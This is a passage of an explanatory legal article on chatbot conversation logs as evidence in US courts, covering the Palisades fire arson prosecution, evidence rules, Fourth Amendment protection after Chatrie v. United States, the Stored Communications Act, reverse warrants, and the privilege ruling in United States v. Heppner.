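# AI privilege, the third-party doctrine and chatbot logs as evidence in US courts

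## The Palisades fire prosecution and how chatbot logs reach a jury

Federal agents arrested Jonathan Rinderknecht, a 29-year-old former Uber driver, on October 7, 2025, and accused him of starting what became the Palisades Fire. The fire burned through the Pacific Palisades neighborhood of Los Angeles in January 2025, killing 12 people and destroying more than 6,800 structures. The Justice Department's *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint* listed witness statements, video, cellphone data and fire analysis among the grounds for the charge. In the affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), an agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) also quoted what Rinderknecht had typed into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

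A chat log is the record of a user's prompts and the replies from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. It may be stored on the provider's servers, the user's device, or both. Prosecutors and civil litigants in the United States now use chat logs as evidence, and legal scholars and practicing lawyers disagree about what, if anything, should keep them out of court. Some look to the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement and some to the existing privileges for dealings between lawyers and clients. Others want a new privilege or confidentiality law for AI. In Rinderknecht's case, the court admitted his prompts over his lawyer's objections, and a jury then had to decide how much weight to give them.

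The agent quoted three prompts. In July 2024 Rinderknecht asked for a "dystopian painting" in which a crowd flees a burning forest toward a gate with a dollar sign on it, while the rich on the other side laugh and dance. In November 2024 he wrote that he had burned a Bible and "felt so liberated"; he had told a relative about the burning in August. At about 12:17 a.m. on January 1, 2025, while on the phone to 911 to report a brush fire on a hill he had just walked down, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault for a fire that starts because of their cigarettes. ChatGPT said yes and explained why. Firefighters soon suppressed the brush fire, known as the Lachman Fire, but investigators concluded that it smoldered underground among roots until high winds revived it on January 7.

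### How investigators and litigants obtain a log

The most direct way to get a chatbot log is from the user's device. Police seize a phone or computer, get a warrant to search it, and copy whatever the chatbot's app or the browser has kept, though they may first have to get past a lock. Rinderknecht refused to give agents his passwords and told them it "would take thousands of years" to get into his iPhone, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026), a trial report that News Times reprinted at length. Agents still retrieved data from two of his phones.

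Investigators can also serve a warrant on the provider. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* relayed a Forbes story about what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. A Homeland Security unit wanted to identify the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. Stanford CIS (2025), the university's Center for Internet and Society, observed that the warrant concerned one specific user whom agents already had reason to suspect. A reverse warrant names no suspect and instead seeks to identify users who were at a place, ran a search or typed a prompt. Stanford CIS (2026) later noted that the agents had relied on the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 federal statute on when service providers may or must disclose users' stored communications.

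Private litigants have a harder time getting chat logs from providers. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally forbids the company to hand over the contents of conversations in response to a civil subpoena, so an opponent in a lawsuit asks the user for them. In civil discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, each side can demand documents from the other, including chat logs, if they are relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The user must produce logs that meet these conditions, and a judge can penalize a party who deletes them instead. An employer or a divorcing spouse can make such a demand without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime.

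Rinderknecht's logs came from both his phone and OpenAI, which an Associated Press report on the opening of the trial named among the sources of the digital records in evidence (Newsday, 2026). Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) quoted a statement, evidently OpenAI's, confirming that the company had "responded to standard law enforcement requests" about him. Investigators also obtained the cigarette question from a three-minute screen recording that Rinderknecht had made on his iPhone.

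The dates also suggest that the chatbot logs came from more than one source. Agents interviewed Rinderknecht on January 24, 2025, and seized his devices. The lead investigator testified that about a week later, Rinderknecht was asking ChatGPT how to make sure that everything was gone from an iCloud account. Agents cannot have found that prompt on a phone they already held, so they must have got it from OpenAI or from a device they obtained afterward. They never recovered the full contents of the iCloud account. Wiping a phone or a cloud backup does not delete the chatbot company's copy of a conversation.

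### Fourth Amendment protection and privilege

The debate involves two legal questions that people often merge. The Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains a log. It generally requires a warrant for a search, and a judge can suppress evidence that agents gathered unlawfully. It does not bind private parties. It may also fail to protect a log from the government because, under the third-party doctrine, a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to a third party. That doctrine is at issue in the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States*.

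Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of court, however relevant they are and whoever holds the records. If a husband's lawyer demands his wife's chat logs in a divorce, she cannot object under the Fourth Amendment, because no government agent is conducting a search, but she could object if a privilege covered the conversations. A privilege would also apply against a prosecutor with a valid warrant, so defendants have tried to bring chatbot conversations under the lawyer-related privileges. The defendant in *United States v. Heppner* tried this and failed.

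On April 15, 2026, a federal judge rejected Rinderknecht's Fourth Amendment argument and refused to suppress the evidence from the search warrants, including ChatGPT images of a burning city found on his phone (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). The defense had challenged the grounds for the warrants, but the judge found that the government had relied on more than his presence near the scene. Agents had obtained more than 40 warrants for his home, vehicle and digital records, so prosecutors did not need the third-party doctrine. A new privilege for conversations with AI systems, or AI privilege, would have given his lawyer a separate objection that warrants could not overcome.

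### The rules for admitting a log

Even when a chatbot log was lawfully seized and no privilege protects it, it must meet further conditions under the Federal Rules of Evidence before a jury can see it. Prosecutors can easily meet most of them.

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Motive matters in an arson trial, so months of angry messages about the rich are relevant, though they don't show who set the fire.

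Authentication requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the prosecutor claims. The evidence must support findings that the record is a true copy and that the defendant typed the prompts. A certificate from the provider or a forensic examiner can authenticate the copy. Authorship usually depends on circumstances, such as whose phone held the app, who controlled the account and whether the messages mention things that only the user would know. A shared family account could make authorship much harder to prove. Authorship was not a problem with Rinderknecht's screen recording, because it places the cigarette question in the same three minutes as his calls to 911.

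The hearsay rule ordinarily stops a party from proving something by quoting what a person said outside court. A party's own statements are exempt when the opponent offers them, so prosecutors could show Rinderknecht's prompts without calling him as a witness. The exemption does not apply when a defendant offers his own statements, so a defendant who wants jurors to see his calmer or kinder prompts needs another ground, such as the exception for statements about a present state of mind or the rule that lets a party complete a misleading excerpt. Hearsay is by definition a statement by a person, so the rule does not cover the chatbot's replies, which lawyers mostly offer as context for the prompts.

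A chatbot's replies can still influence jurors. Bloomberg reported that jurors saw a transcript in which ChatGPT rejected Rinderknecht's request for an image of burning trees and drowning people, citing a content policy against "the depiction of widespread suffering." He answered, "That's the reality," and swore at the chatbot when it kept refusing. Jurors can't learn from such a refusal whether the user is dangerous, because it results from a company's rules about images, and the defense can't cross-examine the chatbot.

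A judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Judge Anne Hwang, who presided over the case, did so at a pretrial hearing in May, when she barred prosecutors from introducing AI-generated pictures of a burning city, as the Associated Press' *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused* (2026) reported. The pictures had survived the Fourth Amendment challenge only weeks before. Defense attorney Steve Haney had called them "very, very prejudicial" and said prosecutors were taking them out of context. Hwang let the jury see the prompts. Reporters recorded Haney's argument but not her full reasoning, though the distinction is easy to defend. The prompts are the defendant's own words, while the pictures contain hundreds of details he never chose, so they add little about his state of mind and may greatly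 affect how jurors feel about him.

The rules also bar prosecutors from arguing that a defendant has a bad character and therefore probably committed the crime, though they may use his other acts to show motive or intent. On June 10, Hwang instructed the jury that the ChatGPT records and internet searches were not evidence of the central arson claims, and that they could consider them only for motive, state of mind or intent. Two days later she admonished the lawyers because Uber passengers and police officers had speculated about the defendant's general character. Jurors who have just read a man's complaints about his loneliness may find it hard to separate his motive or intent from his character.

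### What a prompt can prove

The Justice Department's *United States v. Jonathan Rinderknecht* lists the three counts in the indictment: destruction of property by means of fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and timber set afire. Prosecutors had no eyewitness, but they had phone data placing Rinderknecht in a clearing about 30 feet from the fire's origin, his mistaken or false account of where he first saw the flames, and a barbecue lighter from his car with his DNA on it. They intended to use chat logs to show his motive.

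Michael Montevidoni, the ATF agent who led the investigation, reviewed more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT. He testified that Rinderknecht used the chatbot as a "diary" for grievances about wealth and climate change, and that these grievances intensified through 2024 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind*). Prosecutor Matt O'Brien also compared the chats to a diary and quoted the question "Why am I so angry all the time?" (Hannah, *A vengeful arsonist or a convenient scapegoat?*). Kevin Kelm, a behavioral expert, then testified that the conduct fit that of an arsonist who wants revenge on society. The diary comparison also fits the law, since US courts recognize no general privilege for diaries.

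A prompt's value as evidence depends on how much more likely someone who set the fire would be to type it than someone who did not. If both are about equally likely to type it, the prompt proves little, however alarming it sounds in court. People ask chatbots for dark fiction, type things in anger that they would tell nobody, and look up notorious crimes because everyone is talking about them. Haney made this point about Rinderknecht's repeated Google searches for Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. When he asked Montevidoni whether such a search makes someone an arsonist, the agent replied, "I don't see the connection."

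The dystopian painting is weaker evidence than it first appears. Prosecutors took the request for it as a sign of fascination with fire, but the image could as easily be a political cartoon by someone who sides with the poor. Burning forests are a stock image of climate change, and this painting shows the poor fleeing the fire while the rich enjoy the view.

The size of a log makes the problem worse. If an angry person who has never set a fire mentions burning in one of every thousand messages, a log of 8,000 interactions would contain about eight such messages, more than the agent needed for the affidavit. An investigator who searches a large log for a theme will usually find it, so jurors need to know how common the theme was, what else the log contains, and what investigators did not find. Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026), an Associated Press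 story, reported Haney's argument that investigators never found any searches about arson or the best way to start a fire, or any purchases of fire-starting materials.

Practical questions to a chatbot deserve more weight as evidence than prompts that express a mood. Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT for the address of DoorDash's chief executive, said he was going to kill him, and asked about the executive's security cameras and whether he had children. Those prompts name a target and seek ways to reach him, but they concern a different crime. Luciano-Adams dates them to the summer of 2025, months after the fire, so using them to show what Rinderknecht did on January 1 would rely mostly on the inference from character that the rules forbid. The iCloud question is more relevant. Hayes (2026), in *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*, reported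 that Rinderknecht asked it shortly after agents served a search warrant, and jurors may treat an attempt to destroy evidence as a sign of guilt. But a person whose phones the police have just taken may also want to hide things unrelated to a fire.

The cigarette question is the hardest to interpret. The agent who swore the affidavit took it as an attempt by Rinderknecht to create a record of himself trying to help and to suggest a more innocent explanation for the fire. Investigators had ruled out smoking as the cause because of the weather and how fast the fire grew, and Rinderknecht had given conflicting answers about whether he smoked on the hill that night. The defense argued that the whole sequence showed a man reporting a fire in good faith. Its expert Ed Nordskog, a former fire investigator, accused the government of looking at information "in a very sinister way."

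The forensic finding is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. A man who had smoked on the hillside and then saw flames could not have known that his cigarette was not the cause, and he might well have wanted to know how much trouble he was in. The screen recording is harder to explain as simple worry, though someone alone beside a growing fire might expect to be blamed and want proof that he had called for help. The prompt fits guilt somewhat better than innocence if jurors already believe the rest of the prosecution's case, but it cannot prove much of that case by itself. Agent Montevidoni was similarly cautious when Haney asked whether Rinderknecht had wanted to burn down rich people's houses, saying he could not "speak to the intentions of the defendant."

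### The mistrial and the conviction

The first jury deadlocked on June 26, 2026, with ten of twelve members for acquittal, and Hwang declared a mistrial. One juror who voted not guilty, and who gave her name only as Syrena, said the prosecutors' repeated use of the ChatGPT conversations had angered her. She told reporters that she talks to ChatGPT all the time and that they were disparaging Rinderknecht for "just being human" (Futterman, *Palisades fire arson case ends in mistrial*, NPR, 2026). Loyola Law School professor Laurie Levenson said in the Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) that prosecutors had assumed the ChatGPT evidence would be very persuasive, but at least some jurors did not find it so.

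The logs do not fully explain the deadlock. Syrena also said there was not enough proof and doubted that Rinderknecht had been alone on the hill. Dmitry Gorin, a defense lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal, thought the government's hardest task was to connect the January 1 fire with the disaster six days later. Still, the jury's reaction shows a risk in using chatbot logs as evidence that prosecutors seem not to have expected. Jurors use chatbots too, and they may recognize themselves in the logs.

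Prosecutors retried Rinderknecht in the fall, and on November 20, 2026, a new jury found him guilty of arson and of destruction of property by means of fire (Phillips and Johnson, 2026, *Verdict reached in retrial over deadly California wildfire arson case*). Jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, according to *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the blog Legal Insurrection. How much the chat logs mattered to them remains unclear. Logs can affect a verdict indirectly, because a defendant who testifies can be cross-examined about what he typed. But the conviction is poor evidence that the prompts themselves were any more convincing to jurors than they had been in June.

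### Other prosecutions

Rinderknecht's case is one of a growing number in which chatbot conversations are used as evidence. In August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least a dozen. Any such count is a minimum because many warrants stay sealed and most cases end in a plea, without a trial where reporters could hear the messages.

Chatbot logs serve different purposes in different cases. In the Homeland Security investigation, agents wanted OpenAI's records to help identify the person behind an account on a website, and what the prompts revealed about his feelings hardly mattered. In the Palisades case, Rinderknecht's first jury had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime at all, because the defense said that New Year's fireworks had started the fire. In a homicide prosecution, such as the one over the 2026 killings of students in Florida, which also involves chatbot evidence, the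 killing is often undisputed and the open question is who did it. A prompt about a weapon or the disposal of a body, typed within hours of a death, would bear directly on that question. No reported entry in Rinderknecht's log from before January 1 was as specific about setting a fire.

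## Whether the government needs a warrant for chatbot logs

The agents who investigated Rinderknecht had warrants, so the judge did not have to decide whether they needed one to read his chat logs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) reported no known federal ruling on the point. The answer depends on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their logs, the test courts use to decide whether a government intrusion is a Fourth Amendment search. If they do, police generally need a warrant, which requires them to show a judge probable cause and describe what they are looking for. Otherwise, the Constitution would let police demand the logs with a subpoena, which requires much less evidence, and users would have to rely on statutes and the provider's own policies for protection.

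### The third-party doctrine before 2026

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his canceled checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover almost everything people do online, because some company usually keeps a record of it.

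The Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to cell-site records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records from a suspect's wireless carriers, without a warrant, showing which cell sites his phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they were far more revealing than checks or phone numbers because they tracked the suspect's movements, even into homes and doctors' offices. It also reasoned that he had not truly "shared" them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on and people can hardly manage without one. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and many lower courts then read *Carpenter* narrowly when police used other kinds of digital surveillance.

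### What the Court decided in Chatrie

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Chatrie had turned on Location History, an optional Google service that recorded his phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that it had never needed a warrant because he had chosen to give Google the data.

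On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States*. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that obtaining even two hours of location data is a search, because a short window does little to protect people when the police can choose any two hours from a complete record. Chatrie's opting in did not change the result. Google had prompted users repeatedly, warning some that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and had not explained how the government might get the data. Kagan also wrote that nearly everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, takes some kind of opt-in. People do not, in the sense that matters, share private information with a company "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

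Kagan also described the location records as "a personal journal" that the user consults and can edit. She compared them to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as his own even though they are stored on Google's servers. Lawyers who want to extend the decision to chatbots rely heavily on this comparison.

The Court left open whether the search was reasonable. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had ruled against Chatrie, to consider whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each of its three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps invalid because officers, not a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely.

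Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would have scrapped the reasonable-expectation test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "papers, and effects," and Gorsuch concluded that the location data were Chatrie's effects, meaning his personal property. In its terms, Google called the data the user's information, let him edit, export or delete them, and promised to guard them against unauthorized access. On this view, Chatrie still owned the data Google held, just as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car. *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* (Harper, 2026) defends this approach as having a firmer legal basis than judges' sense of what ought to be private. A chatbot user could make the same argument if the provider's terms give users similar control over their conversations.

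Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that *Miller* settled the matter. He reasoned that Google, like the bank in that case, was not a neutral custodian, because it used the data for its own business, including advertising, and told users that it might share the data with law enforcement. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion, adding that she did not object to *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. In a passage that she did not join, Alito asked how courts would now distinguish location data from a person's Google searches, Amazon purchases or Venmo payments. He considered those three kinds of records plainly unprotected under existing law but predicted that the majority's limits would not last.

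Commentators also expect the decision to affect more than location data. Solove's *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026) concludes that it dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, from WilmerHale, which had filed a brief supporting neither side, is more cautious. It notes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law, but predicts that courts will be more likely to protect data the more users treat it as their own and the more it reveals about them.

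### Applying Chatrie to a chat log

Chat logs easily meet the first of *Carpenter*'s two conditions. The government argued in *Chatrie* that a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit, but a chatbot prompt often does. The digital-rights group EFF cites users asking how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship, and argues that chat logs deserve the same protection as email. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, an account of a practitioners' panel held before the *Chatrie* decision, reports a similar argument based on *Carpenter*: a stored chat history lets police look back over a person's private thoughts with little effort, limited only by how long the provider keeps it. A log full of recipes reveals much less, but whether police conducted a search does not depend on what they find.

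Whether users have shared their prompts is a harder question. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not shared his location in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it." A chatbot user does want the provider to use the prompt, since the chatbot can't answer without it. Location History also runs in the background, whereas a chatbot user writes a prompt and sends it to the company. A prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI is the recipient of the message and, like the recipient of a letter, is free to show it to the police.

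But people also want Google to use their location for directions and recommendations, and the Court protected that data anyway. People can want a company's software to process their data without wanting its employees to read it. Denying protection to whatever a computer processes for a user would also threaten online documents and calendars, which Kagan listed among the things people reasonably consider private. The panelists argued that chatbots are becoming as indispensable as phones. That is doubtful for many users, but it is less important after *Chatrie*, in which the Court refused to let Fourth Amendment protection depend on how many people use a particular feature.

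*Chatrie* does not settle the matter by itself, because it is about location. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, advised defense lawyers to combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010). In that case the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering four states, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents of emails stored with a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to get them. The comparison with email is good, though imperfect because a chatbot company's system produces the reply instead of carrying the message to somebody else. In both cases the user writes the words and leaves them on a company's server, and a chatbot user may never have meant another person to read them.

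Human review is a bigger weakness in the user's case. In *Miller*, the fact that bank employees saw the customer's records in the ordinary course of business counted against him. The *Warshak* court did not think a provider's limited right of access defeated a user's expectation of privacy, but it suggested that an announced intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails might. Some chatbot terms allow staff or contractors to review conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* concerns a proposed class action in which two users accuse OpenAI of letting outside companies review chats without consent. This is an allegation, and the users say they did not expect such review. A prominent warning that people routinely read conversations would hurt a user's case more than a clause allowing occasional safety checks. The panelists also thought a user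 might have a weaker claim if other companies' plug-ins or AI agents had access to the conversation.

Some judges have treated a prompt as a voluntary disclosure. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations to the news organizations and authors suing it over copyright. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he regarded the conversations as "voluntarily disclosed" to the company. But his ruling concerned civil discovery, not a Fourth Amendment search, and came before *Chatrie*.

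Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, made a more careful case for limits in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026). He accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers" but argued that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over his location records and had voluntarily turned on Location History. Kerr was not writing about chatbots, and his argument could support either side. A saved conversation that the user can reopen or delete resembles something in a locker, but typing a prompt is at least as voluntary as turning on Location History.

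The case for protection is stronger overall, at least for an ordinary private conversation with a consumer chatbot, but this is still a prediction about how courts will rule. When Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote in July 2026, neither the Supreme Court nor the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for their region, had decided the question. No reported ruling since then appears to have applied *Chatrie* to a chat log.

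### The Stored Communications Act

Congress may already have required a warrant through the Stored Communications Act. The Act covers companies that carry electronic communications, such as email providers, and "remote computing" services, such as cloud storage. It protects the contents of a communication more strongly than records about it, such as the customer's name. Contents include any information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning."

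A court could still decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, since communication normally involves two people and Congress wrote the definitions in 1986. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, both experts on digital surveillance, use the Act's legislative history to argue that a prompt counts as contents even if no person receives it. Riana Pfefferkorn, who works on surveillance law at Stanford, presents their argument in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* and agrees with it. She points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer answers. She would count the chatbot's replies as contents too. The practitioners on the panel thought this reading reasonable, but warned that a court could reject it because the definitions are outdated.

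The Act lets the government obtain the contents of some older or remotely stored material without a warrant if it has a subpoena or court order and notifies the user. The *Warshak* court held this unconstitutional for email, and technology companies now commonly insist on a warrant for contents. OpenAI's policy is to release user content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent." xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders, though the FBI used a warrant to get one suspect's Grok prompts. Because investigators already tend to get warrants, a constitutional ruling would matter most if a provider became less strict or Congress weakened the Act.

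### A named suspect's logs

A defendant can still challenge a demand for chatbot logs after the government gets a warrant, as Richard Kim did in *United States v. Kim*. Prosecutors charged Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, with deceiving investors and misusing their money, and they sought his ChatGPT records from OpenAI. On June 15, 2026, his lawyers asked the court to block the demand, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose privileged work with his lawyers. Lee (2026) reported in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

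Prosecutors had a warrant, so the ruling does not establish that they needed one. It does show that a warrant requirement may give users only modest protection. If there is good reason to believe a suspect discussed a fraud with ChatGPT, a judge can authorize a search of those conversations. The defense can still object to a warrant that covers years of unrelated chats about health or family, much as it could object if police investigating one invoice seized every document in a house. A warrant can be limited by date and subject, although someone may still have to read many irrelevant chats to find the relevant ones.

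### Everyone who typed a prompt

After a burglary with no suspect, police might seek a reverse warrant ordering OpenAI to identify every user who had asked how to disable a particular alarm in the previous month. The company would have to search the conversations of people with no connection to the crime, and the results might include locksmiths, novelists and worried homeowners. The police might have good reason to think the burglar was among the users identified, but no reason to suspect most of the others.

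*Chatrie* left open whether any warrant can authorize such a search. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), unrelated to the 1979 case, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, an open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. Kerr argued in his brief that a geofence warrant can be valid if it is narrow enough in time and space. Prompts have no equivalent of a 150-meter circle, so a warrant would have to limit the search by dates and wording. That could work for a long, unusual sentence, but a search for a common question might identify thousands of people.

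Courts disagree about how to treat the similar problem of search engine records. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police investigating a fatal arson in Denver used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the house's address. The Colorado Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in search history and said that judges must review such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because searches involve free expression. The privacy interest rests on Colorado's constitution, so other states need not follow that part of the ruling, but Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that the free-expression point rests on federal law and applies even more strongly to prompts. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reached a different conclusion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), which William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, summarizes as holding that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected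 Google search records. The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Chatrie* makes the third-party doctrine reasoning in *Kurtz* less secure, but it did not rule on search queries.

Pfefferkorn reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize reverse searches at all and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. Ohm expects police to start using them on chatbots because the logs contain so much evidence.

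The 2025 Maine warrant to OpenAI, part of the Homeland Security investigation of a child abuse website, falls between a targeted warrant and a reverse warrant. The suspect had told an undercover agent about two prompts unrelated to the crime, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant specified the account by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's reply, and demanded the user's name, internet addresses and other identifying data for April 2025. The Congressional Research Service says it may be the first federal reverse warrant for chatbot data, while Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted.

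The warrant was a reverse warrant because it required OpenAI to identify a user from what he had typed. It was unusually narrow because agents knew their suspect had typed those words, so there was little danger of exposing strangers. A warrant for everyone who had asked about Sherlock Holmes could have exposed many. The technique may still make broader demands more likely, since a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably find many. Stanford CIS asked how far back OpenAI can search and whether prosecutors might look for a friendly judge to approve a broader request.

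Geofence warrants show how quickly such a practice can spread. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Chatbot companies would find it harder to do the same while their models run on company servers, but they could keep conversations for less time. OpenAI's policy requires law enforcement to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue," a requirement most broad reverse demands could not meet. EFF wants companies to commit to fighting bulk orders in court, warning users before complying with a demand, and publishing how many demands they receive.

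### Logs that police obtained unlawfully

Even if courts decide that police need a warrant for chat logs, prosecutors can still use any log obtained with a valid one, as they did with Rinderknecht's prompts. A defendant who proves that a search was unlawful may still fail to keep the evidence out, because under the good-faith exception courts generally admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data anyway. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie's claim despite his victory.

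The courts in *Warshak* and *Seymour* both recognized a privacy interest but allowed the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith. This good-faith exception should become less useful to the government as the law gets clearer, since an officer cannot reasonably ignore a settled rule. But the first defendants to challenge searches of their chat logs may establish a right that helps only later defendants. The Stored Communications Act helps defendants even less at trial because it has no provision for suppressing evidence. If a defendant shows only that the police violated the Act, the jury will usually still see the log.

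## Whether existing legal privileges cover chatbot conversations

Two existing legal protections might keep a chat log out of court even when police had a valid warrant. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine limits an opponent's access to materials prepared for litigation. Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, unsuccessfully claimed both for his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

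### The ruling in Heppner

Heppner used Claude in 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but they had not suggested using it. He produced reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law, and later shared them with his lawyers. In November 2025, FBI agents searched his home and seized papers and electronic devices. The seized material included about 31 documents that recorded these conversations. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled on privilege.

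Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Claude. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question. He thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough by itself to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. Some commentators had compared Claude to an online word processor, but he answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that recognized privileges depend on a trusting human relationship.

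He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. He cited Judge Stein's ruling in the OpenAI copyright case for the view that users have little privacy interest in what they voluntarily disclose to an AI company.

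Rakoff thought Heppner's purpose in using Claude was perhaps a closer question. The defense said he had used it in order to talk to his lawyers. But because his lawyers had not told him to use it, the judge considered only whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. The disclaimer is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted, which was evidently legal analysis. This hardly helps him, though, because wanting Claude's advice is different from wanting a lawyer's. It also didn't matter that he gave the documents to his lawyers afterward, because giving an unprivileged document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

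The judge left open whether privilege could apply if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional working as the lawyer's agent, whose dealings with a client can be privileged. Bloomberg Government's *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?* notes that he also did not address documents that lawyers make with AI, or a client's use of a secure business account. A lawyer's instruction would not change the provider's privacy policy, so a lawyer who relies on the judge's remark should also choose the account carefully.

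*Heppner* is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. A jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and three other charges in May 2026, according to *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York). In October, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the court had postponed his sentencing without setting a new date and that he planned to appeal. A defendant ordinarily can't appeal a conviction until after sentencing, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, may not review the privilege ruling for some time. The Second Circuit could also uphold the conviction without deciding the privilege question if the documents made no difference to the verdict.

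Prosecutors had a practical reason to be careful with the documents. At the February hearing, a defense lawyer warned that using them at trial could make his firm a witness, and the judge suggested that this would risk a mistrial, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says*.

### Work product and the conflict with Warner

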